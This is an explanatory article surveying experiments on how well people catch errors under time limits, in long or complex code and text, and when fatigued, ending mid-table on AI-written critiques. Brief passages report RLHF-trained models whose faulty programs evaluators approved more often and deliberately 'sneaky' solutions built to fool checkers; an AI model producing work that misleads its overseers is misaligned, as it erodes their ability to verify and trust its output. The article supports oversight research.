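The model trained for checkability solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the one trained only for correctness, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They propose having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their test with a smaller model, the rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for their version of the earlier method. The rewritten solutions were generally shorter and better structured. Kim and Lee did not test them on people,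 so it is unknown whether human reviewers catch more errors in them.

The human evidence on the sneaky solutions is weaker because it comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues themselves call "potentially flawed". Ten contractors, with one minute per solution, judged the rounds in order over about a month. Practice would have raised their accuracy over that time, but it fell from round to round. The decline could reflect subtler errors, fatigue or both.

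### Why a fixed limit can't show an effect of time

Wen's evaluators had ten minutes for every program, whichever version of the model had written it, so the difference in their error rates is an effect of the programs. The experiment does not show what would have happened with five minutes or twenty.

The published results fit two explanations equally well. Evaluators may have approved faulty programs only because time ran out, with their search following the random-search formula. Doubling the time to twenty minutes would then square the share of errors they miss, reducing wrong approvals from 29.6% to 8.8% for programs from before RLHF and from 47.9% to 22.9% for those from after it. Alternatively, the evaluators may have already run every kind of test they could think of after ten minutes, in which case they would still wrongly approve 29.6% and 47.9% with twenty.

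How much of the allotted time people used is only weak evidence of whether more time would have helped. Programmers spent about nine of their ten minutes on average, so many would probably have continued if they could. But they were writing simple tests, and the faulty programs passed such tests, so another ten minutes would have helped only if they had spent it differently.

Comparing quick and slow reviews within a study doesn't solve the problem either. People spend longer on answers they find difficult, so slow reviews can contain more mistakes even if extra time helps. In the mathematics experiment, how long contractors took depended partly on how confusing the solutions were.

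Comparing studies with different time limits doesn't isolate the effect of time, because too much else differs between them. This is true even within the Kirchner paper, where the pilot allowed one minute and the main experiment 45 seconds, because the solutions and the judges also differed. To measure the effect of time, researchers have to give comparable people the same material under different limits.

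### Sixty seconds, ninety or two minutes

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a small comparison of this kind in an appendix. The study tested whether people answer more accurately after reading an argument for each of two options, one right and one wrong. In the main experiment, 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds with a story, usually of about 5,000 words. One group saw only the story, a second also saw quotations that human writers had chosen to support each option, and a third saw the story, the quotations and the writers' arguments.

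The researchers used several methods to select the wrong options. Depending on the method, accuracy was 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, 72.3% to 74.0% with quotations, and 67.7% to 71.7% with quotations and arguments. People were more accurate when pointed to the relevant passages, but adding arguments gave no further improvement.

While the writers were still producing the arguments, a smaller group of crowdworkers judged them under varying time limits. In the first round, these judges had 60 seconds. Several said this was too short to read the arguments, so in the second round the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half of the questions. In the third, they allowed 120 seconds for half and 90 for the rest. Increasing the limit from 60 to 90 seconds improved accuracy only very slightly, and overall the judges were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90.

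This is weak evidence that time doesn't matter, for three reasons. First, some of the changes in the limit came between rounds, and by the later rounds judges had more practice and writers had received feedback on which arguments worked. Practice would make extra time look more useful than it was, and more persuasive wrong arguments would make it look less useful. Second, judges didn't have to use all their time. In the main experiment, the typical judge answered about a minute into the 90 seconds, and judges who took longer on average were no more accurate. Third, even two minutes is far too short to read a 5,000-word story, and Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that people may have rushed at all three limits.

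*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, gave judges more time and added counter-arguments in which writers attacked each other's arguments. The 16 judges had five minutes for each judgement. The researchers set this generous limit after a pilot in which good judges took a median of about two minutes once they could see the story. Judges who saw only quotations were correct 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments were correct 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the pay so that judges would earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, judges gave fewer wrong answers, but about as many with arguments as without.

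The five-minute limit left ample time to read the arguments, so a lack of reading time probably isn't why they failed. But it was too short to read the whole story, and debate might work better if judges could check each claim properly.

### Forty-five seconds or no limit

For the same kind of question, a large difference in time has a large effect on accuracy. To build their dataset, Pang and colleagues had crowdworkers answer each question under two conditions. In one, they read the question and its four options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and five more to choose an answer. In the other, they read the whole passage with no time limit and answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. Individual accuracy was 48.2% with the limit and 91.2% without it, compared with 25% for guessing.

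The 43-point gap overstates the effect of time on an ordinary question. Question writers earned a bonus when most of the hurried readers got a question wrong and most of the unhurried ones got it right, so they were paid to widen the gap. Readers also earned more for a correct answer without the time limit (50 cents) than with it (20 cents). The unhurried readers' votes helped decide which answers were correct, but this problem is probably minor, since the majority vote of a new set of readers agreed with the official answers on 93.5% of a sample of 367 questions.

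Skill also changed the effect of the time limit. The hurried readers' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, even though the writers were trying to defeat them. The researchers think the readers had found better ways to search the text. An experienced reviewer who knows where errors tend to be may similarly be less affected by a deadline than a newcomer.

These people answered the questions themselves and had no answer to check. The result is still relevant to Wen's reading task, which used questions from the same dataset. Three minutes is a small fraction of the time the unhurried readers took, and those readers chose the right option nine times in ten. Many of the wrong approvals on the reading task therefore likely came from a lack of time. Nobody has shown this directly, because the unhurried readers did not face a persuasive argument for the wrong option. There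 is no such comparison for the programs, and it is less certain that a longer limit would have helped there, because the evaluators relied on simple tests.

### Time pressure in software work

Software researchers often treat haste as a cause of missed defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists several effects of pressure on reviewers, including hurried inspection and "looks good to me" approvals, but relies on earlier studies for these claims.

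Some experiments have deliberately put people under time pressure. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of the research, describes one by Mäntylä and Itkonen on manual testing, in which people look for defects by using a program instead of reading its code. Testers under time pressure found fewer defects but worked more efficiently. Mäntylä and Itkonen calculated that a group of hurried testers could find about as many defects as unhurried ones with 59% less effort, or 71% more defects with the same effort, though someone would then have to sort out the duplicates. In another controlled experiment by Mäntylä and colleagues, which included reviewing written software requirements, people were also more efficient under time pressure.

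Diminishing returns explain why one hurried tester is more efficient, but they don't explain the 71%. In the random-search formula only the total time matters, so dividing the same number of minutes among more people doesn't change the result. The hurried testers must have worked faster, or different people must have noticed different defects. Either way, several short reviews by different people may catch more than one long review, although what holds for testing a program may not hold for reading code.

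Results from other occupations suggest that the effect of time pressure depends on the task. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017), which analysed 1,270 papers, reports that time pressure increases errors more on complex tasks than on simple ones and affects experienced workers less. An auditing study in the collection found that time pressure had a larger effect on complex tasks, but a simulation of office work found that accuracy did not fall when demands rose. The auditing result fits the earlier calculation for errors spread over two distant lines.

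## Experiments on length, complexity and the position of an error

Auditors under time pressure did worse on complex tasks. Similarly, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* that developers accepted incorrect suggestions significantly more often when the code was complex. In their experiment, 385 developers reviewed a set of code changes and decided whether to accept suggested replacement lines, which platforms such as GitHub let users do with one click. The code was simple or complex, and the suggestions were correct or incorrect and labelled as human or AI work.

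These acceptances are wrong approvals, which Singh and colleagues call "over-compliance". They had predicted the increase, reasoning that complex code takes up more attention and leaves more doubt, so reviewers rely on rules of thumb and whatever suggestion is available. In signal detection terms, such reviewers have become less ready to object, so they should also reject fewer correct suggestions. But the increase in wrong approvals could also mean that complexity reduces reviewers' sensitivity, in which case they would reject more correct suggestions.

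A controlled experiment is better evidence about the effect of complexity than a comparison of easy and hard changes in ordinary work, where the easy and hard changes usually have different authors and reviewers. But complex code is often longer, so the effect is due to complexity alone only if the simple and complex versions were otherwise alike.

The human or AI label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no clear sign that complexity mattered more under one label than the other. A small effect could still have gone unnoticed. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments with different results. In one, 37 students accepted code changes slightly less often when the label named an older kind of automated repair tool. In the other, with 28 participants, those who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort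 into some kinds of checking and did better at repairing it. In Rahman and colleagues' own survey of 239 practitioners, 65% said they initially trust AI-written changes less than human ones. Singh's result suggests that such distrust may not make people stricter when they judge a particular suggestion.

Reviewers don't always lean towards approval. In *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci, 2024), 72 master's students judged security fixes from automated repair tools and recognised wrong fixes more easily than correct ones.

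### The same bug in the first file or the last

Code review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this affects which bugs reviewers find. The researchers wrote a change spanning five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each and planted one bug in the first file and a different one in the last. For about half of the participants, they swapped the positions of these two files by renaming them. Each bug's position therefore varied while the code around it and the total length of the change stayed the same.

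One bug was in a discount rule that should have covered customers at membership levels 2 to 4 but skipped level 2. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program apply the default shipping charge on top of the British one. Participants were asked to review the code as they normally would and did not know that the researchers had planted bugs. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, 106 completed it and met the researchers' criteria, and 72 of those 106 were software developers.

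| Planted bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped membership level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report an effect for only one type of bug, because the difference was statistically significant for the skipped level but not for the missing "break". But both differences are in the same direction, and the groups were so small that the estimates are too imprecise to show that position matters for one bug and not the other.

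Comparing the two bugs within each person gives a clearer answer. Fifty participants found exactly one bug; 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

Part of the explanation is that people had the last file on their screens for less time, an average of 6.1 minutes compared with 8.6 for the first. Under the random-search formula, that reduction would lower the catch rate for the skipped level from 61% to about 49%, and for the missing "break" from 52% to about 41%. Shorter viewing could therefore account for the whole drop for the missing "break" and about half of the drop for the skipped level. This calculation is rough because a file can be on the screen without anyone reading it.

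Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention declines as people work down a list, or that the earlier files use up their working memory, the short-term store that people use while reasoning. The experiment can't distinguish either explanation from reviewers simply deciding to finish quickly. Reviewers also seem unaware of the effect, since about three-quarters said when asked afterwards that position had not influenced whether they found the bugs.

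The same paper examined 219,476 pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether a file contained tests. Comment counts don't show how many bugs reviewers found, and nobody knows how many errors the later files contained. But the pattern suggests that reviewers also neglect later files outside the experiment.

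The random-search model assumes that a reviewer spreads effort evenly over the work. If people give the beginning more than its share, errors near the end are harder to catch than average, and longer work has more material far from the beginning. The researchers expected a stronger effect in larger changes but limited theirs to five files because they feared that a longer review would deter participants.

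### Small changes and large ones

The effect of length is harder to isolate than the effect of position. In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to the text editor jEdit. Most of the bugs were planted, but three were already in the original code. Reviewers had no time limit.

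| Change | Lines shown | Complexity score | Average time | Lines per minute | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 12 | 8.5 minutes | 4 | 59% |
| Large A | 490 | 57 | 23.9 minutes | 21 | 35% |
| Large B | 233 | 83 | 26.9 minutes | 9 | 35% |

The complexity score (cyclomatic complexity) counts the independent paths through the code. Change A was about twice as long as change B but less complex, and reviewers caught 35% of the bugs in each. The two changes contained different bugs, so the equal catch rates don't show that length and complexity do equal harm.

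For a fairer comparison, Baum and colleagues looked at one kind of bug that appeared in both the small change and change A, a function call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) caught it. Change A had two such bugs, and reviewers caught each one 32% to 40% of the time, depending on the bug and whether they reviewed A before or after B. For each of these two bugs, ten of the 25 people who reviewed A first missed it but caught the one in the small change, and nobody did the reverse.

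Reviewers were thus about half as likely to catch the same kind of mistake in the large change. They also spent less than a fifth as much time per line there. If detection followed the basic random-search formula, that difference alone would cut the catch rate from 76% to about 22%. Reviewers did better than this, perhaps because much of change A was relocated code that they could safely skim. The lower catch rate could therefore have come entirely from reviewers not increasing their time in proportion to the work, without any separate effect of complexity.

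Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes overloaded reviewers or reviewers decided to put in less effort. Overload should have hurt people with less working memory the most, but the data showed no clear sign of this. Motivation may have played a part. Sixteen of the people who started the experiment did the reviews in a quiet room at the company where they all worked. Participants there caught 43% of the bugs, compared with 36% for online participants, but found slightly fewer per hour.

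The small change also always came first, as a warm-up, so tiredness or declining patience may have contributed to the difference. However, reviewers caught the swapped values about as often in their second large review as in their first.

To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to put the same faulty passage into different amounts of correct code of similar difficulty. Otherwise, longer passages tend to differ in other ways. In Kirchner and colleagues' mathematics experiment, for example, the longer solutions were also less readable. Company records of change size have the same problem, because large changes are usually more complicated. Baum and colleagues did not try to separate size from complexity, since the two are often highly correlated.

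*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) tested another approach, which is to keep the total amount of work the same but divide it differently. In the experiment, 28 developers reviewed code changes either whole or split into smaller ones. Splitting reduced the number of wrongly reported issues but did not affect the number of defects that reviewers found.

The random-search formula predicts the second result, because dividing the same lines into smaller parts doesn't give reviewers any more time per line. False alarms, which the formula doesn't cover, may have fallen because reviewers saw fewer unrelated edits at once and so were less likely to mistake an intended change for a bug. With only 28 people, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in the catch rate. Splitting a change may also have a different effect in ordinary work, where each part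 might get its own reviewer or a fresh block of time.

### Errors that span several places

Baum and colleagues found clearer evidence that the difficulty of an error depends on how much a reviewer must hold in mind. Forty-five of their participants took a memory test in which they remembered sequences of three to seven letters while solving simple sums. The researchers compared the scores with the number of bugs each person had caught. Six of the 22 bugs were delocalised, meaning spread over different parts of the code.

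People with higher memory scores tended to catch more of the delocalised bugs, with a rank correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For the other bugs, the correlation was almost exactly zero. Some people with high scores still caught few delocalised bugs, but people with low scores rarely caught many.

This pattern supports the earlier idea that to find a spread-out error, a reviewer must connect its parts as well as read them. It also suggests why a long change might make some errors harder to find than others. A wrong boundary in a single condition is visible on its own line however much code surrounds it, but two lines that contradict each other may be further apart in a longer change. However, the researchers measured memory and could not alter it, so another trait that goes with a good memory could explain the pattern.

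Review time was more strongly associated with catching bugs than memory was. Each additional 15 minutes was associated with roughly one more bug found across the three reviews. But reviewers chose their own times, and careful people may both take longer and notice more, so this doesn't show that making a reviewer slow down would help them catch more bugs. In Fregnan's experiment, the length of the review had no clear association with finding either bug.

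If the distance between related lines is the problem, a review tool could help by showing those lines together. Baum and colleagues tested this by presenting the large changes in different orders. The orders that were better in theory put related parts next to each other and introduced information before the reviewer needed it. Each person saw one large change in one of these orders and the other in a theoretically worse order.

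Reviewers found a median of 10.1 bugs an hour with the better orders and 7.0 with the worse ones, but results varied so much between people that chance could easily explain the difference. The most promising result came from 18 people for whom both orders kept the parts of each file together, as ordinary tools do. Their medians were 8.7 and 5.5 bugs an hour, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. The researchers wanted at least 60 participants, but only 50 finished, and they had to be divided into three groups. The results are consistent with either a useful benefit from better ordering or no benefit.

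Twenty-six participants rated the change in the worse order as more complicated, 13 rated the other change as more complicated, and 11 saw no difference. Some complained of having to jump between distant edits to the same file. But participants' answers to questions about the code showed no reliable improvement in understanding with the better order.

### Errors in whole manuscripts

A scientific paper can contain errors that a reader can find only by comparing distant parts, such as a conclusion that the methods cannot support. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, added eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

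*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of such trials, describes how Godlee's team divided the reviewers into groups. Some did not know who had written the paper, and some had to sign their reports. Neither condition changed how many errors they found, and the group averages were between 1.7 and 2.1. One group did not know it was in a study. The researchers combined its results with those of a similar group that did know, and the average was 1.9, so there is no sign that reviewers did badly merely because they knew it was a test.

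The later trial by Schroter and colleagues gave a similar result. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, which contained nine major errors and five minor ones. In the paper with the lowest score, they found an average of 2.58 major errors.

Reviewers varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. It would have been at most about 1.4 if all reviewers had been equally likely to spot each error and finding one error had no bearing on finding another. Evidently, some reviewers were much more thorough or skilled than others, or reviewers stopped at different points.

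Schroter and colleagues asked reviewers to return each review within three weeks. The reviewers may have spent little of that time on the paper, and spending more might have helped, but experts can miss most of the serious errors in a text even without a severe time limit.

The counts may understate what reviewers could have found, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has enough to recommend rejection and little reason to look for the remaining seven. The number of errors found per reviewer therefore does not directly measure how often a journal would accept a faulty paper. A programmer reviewing code has more reason to continue, because each bug needs its own repair.

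The trials show that reviewers catch few of the errors in whole manuscripts. Neither trial varied the length of a paper while keeping its errors the same, so they can't show whether length or complexity caused the misses, or whether reviewers would catch more in short manuscripts.

The evidence on natural errors doesn't suggest that studies with planted errors underestimate how well reviewers detect errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Many such deficiencies are omissions.

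### Checking AI-drafted clinical text

Experts also miss errors in texts far shorter than a research paper. In a study by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that, in actual use, such drafts tend to be longer than clinicians' own replies and that clinicians almost always need to edit them. The extra length gives clinicians more to check, but comparing AI drafts with human replies can't isolate its effect, because the two also differ in wording and in the errors they contain.

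*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a study of natural errors, suggests that the type of error matters as much as the amount of text. Six physicians edited AI-drafted discharge notes. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented passage and six omissions. The invented passage described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One invented passage is too few to estimate a catch rate.

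The omissions raise a different problem, because a reviewer who doesn't restore a missing detail may have overlooked it or may have judged that it didn't belong in the note. When the same six physicians wrote notes for those cases without AI, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing details were not critical to safety. Researchers who plant omissions therefore need evidence that experts would otherwise have included the missing information, or they will count differences of judgement as errors.

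Physicians can do much better when they check records of their own words. *For the record*, a 2026 review of tools that turn clinical speech into notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations with newer systems that draft the note, editing took an average of 4.5 minutes. Someone checking dictation may remember what they said and notice when a word on the page is different. According to the review, omissions in AI-drafted notes may be particularly hard to spot.

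## Evidence on reviewer fatigue

Reviewers who miss an error late in a long piece of work may be tired. Fatigue can mean a decline in performance within a single session, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It can also mean tiredness that builds up over a long day or follows a lost night's sleep, which can affect a review from the first line.

Norman Mackworth first measured the vigilance decrement in the laboratory in 1948. Royal Air Force observers watched a clock-like hand for two hours and reported whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. After about half an hour, they missed more of these jumps. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the 75 years of research since then, describes similar declines in many other tasks. But most of these tasks used signals that appeared only briefly. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline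 when the signal stays in view. An error in code or text stays on the page, where a reviewer can go back to it, so the laboratory results may not apply.

### How fatigue would show in the data

Fatigue may lower a reviewer's sensitivity to errors, which reduces catches but not false alarms. It may instead raise the reviewer's threshold for objecting, which reduces both without any loss of ability. Mind-wandering also reduces both, so it is hard to distinguish from a higher threshold.

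Small studies can rarely distinguish lost ability from a growing reluctance to object. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and flags 5% of sound answers early in a session, then catches 50% of errors later. If the reviewer has only become more reluctant, signal detection theory predicts that the share of sound answers flagged will fall to 2.9%. With 40 sound answers in each half of the session, that is a drop from two flags to about one. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many laboratory studies had mistaken reluctance for lost ability because false alarms were already too rare to fall much further. Other researchers dispute this.

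Faster decisions are ambiguous too, since people speed up when they stop looking carefully but also when they get better at a task.

### Direct evidence on code and text

In Baum's experiment, developers caught the swapped values about as often whether they reviewed the longer of the two large changes first or second. Judging by average review times, half of them reached this error about 9 minutes into reviewing and the other half about 35 minutes in, so detection showed no sign of declining over roughly the first hour. But with 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate decline, and practice may have hidden one.

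A drop in error detection towards the end of a review isn't necessarily due to fatigue. For example, the position effect that Fregnan and colleagues found could easily be mistaken for fatigue.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) found little change in judges' choices from early to late pairs, but this is only indirect evidence on reviewer fatigue. Tabach had 21 people write short opinion pieces with access to the same chatbot, and warned roughly half of them that an AI detector would scan their work. Then 251 judges saw pairs of pieces, one from each group, and picked the one they thought a human had written. They picked the unwarned writer's piece in 45.87% of early pairs, 45.74% of middle pairs and 46.03% of late pairs.

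These figures are not accuracy rates, because both writers had access to AI and there was no correct answer. The judges were not experts, and each made only about eight choices, which is not much work to get tired from. Judges who got bored could also leave, and only 76 of the 315 sessions ran to the end. The figures are close to the 50% that guessing would give, and each third of the data contains about 670 choices, so chance alone could shift the gap between early and late pairs by about 5 points either way. The results could therefore have looked this flat even if the judges had been purely guessing by the end.

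Data from text annotators can show fatigue over longer periods. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh. Runs of five or more became more common for two of the annotators from the fifth batch on, when agreement also fell most steeply.

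The researchers interpret long runs of the same label as a sign of "autopilot", but a change in the texts could also produce them. If an annotator uses three labels equally often in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels. If one label then fits 60% of the texts and the other two fit 20% each, the average rises to 1.8 even if the annotator is just as careful. Falling agreement makes fatigue a more plausible explanation, but agreement is not the same as accuracy, and three people are too few to generalise from.

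### A night without sleep

Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018) studied the second kind of fatigue in *Need for Sleep*. They asked 45 computer science undergraduates, 23 of whom had agreed to stay awake the night before, to write a small program in 90 minutes, starting at nine in the morning. They then ran 13 hidden checks on each program. On average, programs by students who had slept passed 29% of the checks, and those by students who had stayed awake passed 15%. The second figure was 14% when the researchers left out eight students whose reaction-time tests did not clearly confirm that they had lost sleep.

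The students chose their own groups, because university rules and the law prevented the researchers from making anyone go without sleep. The groups had similar grades and experience, but they may have differed in motivation. The size of the effect is also very uncertain. The researchers' software recognised no development activity from six of the sleepless students and one of the others, so part of the gap may come from people who barely engaged with the task.

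The experiment tested writing code, not reviewing it, and a whole night without sleep is more extreme than a long afternoon of reviews. Reviewing also requires attention and working memory, so sleep loss would probably impair it too, but we don't know by how much. Sleep loss may not make reviewers approve more code. One sleep-deprived student described having doubts about code that would normally have been easy to understand, and such doubts could lead a reviewer to raise false alarms.

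### Repeated approval of AI-written code

There is little direct evidence on fatigue among experts who check AI output. The closest study, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of the reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

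Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The AI-written changes had not become smaller either. The researchers think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers look less closely after many good experiences.

This drift happened over months, with nights and weekends in between, so it is not a vigilance decrement. It may not be a problem. The study did not measure code quality, and the AI agents received updates during the period, so their later work may have deserved more approvals. The researchers interpret the fall in comments as evidence of less inspection, because it was largest among reviewers whose approvals rose most. But reviewers would also write fewer comments if they found fewer problems in the code.

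Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined the wording of 10,104 comments from the same group of reviewers. They found no steady decline in vocabulary, technical detail or requests for action, and the average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Individual reviewers' comments changed over time, but in different directions. Reviewers thus wrote fewer comments, but on average these didn't become shorter or vaguer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were simply reviewing without real effort. Habituation is still possible, because a reviewer who overlooks a bug leaves no comment to analyse.

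*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) used records from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, to compare 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one. Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when they had done more reviews in total, and the paper recommends balancing workloads to avoid fatigue. However, this total doesn't measure how tired a reviewer was on the day, and the busiest reviewers may get the hardest code. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) likewise assumes that decision fatigue leads reviewers to procrastinate or make impulsive comments.

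### Two hours of breast X-rays

Much better data exist for mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening. In England, two trained readers examine each woman's images, usually in batches of a few dozen. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a remedy for the vigilance decrement in a randomised trial with 360 readers and about 1.2 million women. For half of the batches, the second reader worked through the images in the opposite order to the first. Images that one reader saw late in the batch were then seen early by the other, which should help if readers miss more cancers as a batch goes on.

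Changing the reading order made no difference to cancer detection. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they read the cases in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read them in the same order. A later analysis suggested that there was no decline to correct, because individual readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case as in the first. But they asked fewer women to return for more tests, 4.6% at the 40th case compared with 6.4% at the first.

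A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decline to appear. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) therefore used the trial's records to follow readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. At the typical pace, 200 cases take about two hours.

| Cases since last break | Women recalled for tests | Average time per case |
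|---|---|---|
| First cases | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th case | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no statistically significant fall in the share of cancers they caught. Compounded over 200 cases, however, the margin of error ranges from about a fifth lower odds of detecting a cancer to slightly higher odds. In a Norwegian study that the researchers cite, detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, and false alarms fell by more.

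The researchers suggest that readers search for less time and become more reluctant to report a cancer, but don't lose the ability to recognise one. This may matter little for English readers because they start out very willing to recall women, so the cases they stop recalling are mostly harmless. The same shift could let many more errors through if a reviewer of code or text already hesitates to object.

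There are other reasons not to assume that code reviewers would do as well as mammogram readers. A mammogram takes about a minute to read, and an expert can often tell at a glance that something is wrong, whereas a code reviewer may have to keep several files in mind for half an hour. Reversing the order might work better for code than it did for mammograms, because Fregnan's reviewers neglected the last file, but this would need to be tested separately.

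### Practice and the choice to stop

A flat catch rate doesn't prove that nobody got tired, because practice can raise the rate by as much as fatigue lowers it. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) describes annotators who became faster over roughly their first 25 tweets. The researchers used only each person's first 50 tweets, partly to avoid the effects of fatigue, and they saw possible signs of it in the data. Shuffling the items keeps hard ones from clustering at the end, but reviewers still have more practice by then.

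Tired reviewers may also stop working, which makes the effect of fatigue look smaller. Suppose 100 reviewers each catch 60% of errors at first, and half of them tire and fall to 40%. If everyone stays, the late catch rate is 50%. If 40 of the 50 tired reviewers stop, the rate among those who remain is 57%, which hides most of the decline. If reviewers leave difficult cases until last, the effect of fatigue can look larger than it is.

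The mammogram study could check for some of these problems. Its software recorded when readers took cases out of order, and because some readers worked through the batches backwards, differences between the women screened couldn't explain the trend. Recalls and reading times also fell when the researchers looked only at sessions of at least a given length. Readers chose when to take breaks, though, so the results may not apply to reviewers who can't stop when they need to.

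### Session limits, breaks and rotation

A common rule of thumb is that programmers should stop reviewing after 60 to 90 minutes. None of these studies tests that limit for code, and falling productivity alone would not justify it. In the earlier random-search example, which uses invented figures, a fourth half hour on 300 lines adds only 3 percentage points to the catch rate, even if the reviewer is as alert as at the start. To show fatigue, researchers would have to give people new code after 90 minutes and find that they caught fewer errors in it than rested reviewers did. The rule may still be sensible, but as a biological limit it has no better support than Mackworth's half hour or the two hours in breast screening.

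Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe rules that require breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage checks. But in one airport study, screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected simulated threats as often as those on the usual 20-minute shifts.

Breaks often help in the laboratory. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which pausing for 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, a telephone call or feedback on performance could also help, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In breast screening, a break partly restored readers' willingness to recall women, which produced more false alarms but no clear gain in cancers found. The same effect might be useful for a code reviewer who has become too ready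 to approve.

Rotation has less evidence behind it. Yu and colleagues propose limiting how many AI-written changes each person reviews and having somebody check long runs of approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotation and training to recognise fatigue. They are concerned about "approval fatigue", the habit of approving AI agents' many requests without paying close attention. These proposals are untested, and rotation may have a drawback. In the Chromium OS records, reviewers were more likely to catch a security defect when they and the code's author had often reviewed each other's work, and frequent rotation would give them less chance to build that familiarity.

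## OpenAI's experiments with AI-written critiques

With an AI critique, the reviewer starts with a list of suspected errors and has to decide which are real. OpenAI tested how much this helps in two experiments, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024. Reviewers had no tight deadline in the main part of either experiment, so the results mostly concern unhurried work.

### Eight critiques of a summary

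Saunders and colleagues asked paid labellers to criticise short summaries, each covering one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. The researchers chose long passages because they expected critiques to make more difference there. Labellers listed as many faults as they could and read only as much of the passage as they needed. The researchers set no time limit and told labellers to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time.

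Each passage had three kinds of summary. A language model wrote one, and a labeller wrote an honest one and a misleading one with a severe but hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers judged each kind with or without AI critiques, which made six conditions, and a different labeller handled each condition.

Labellers with AI help saw up to eight distinct critiques from a critic model. Each critique appeared with the model's own estimate of how helpful it was, and the list was sorted by that score. Labellers could copy a critique into their answer with one click and then edit it. The same model also wrote the AI summaries, and it had learned to write critiques by imitating ones from the same pool of labellers.

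| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
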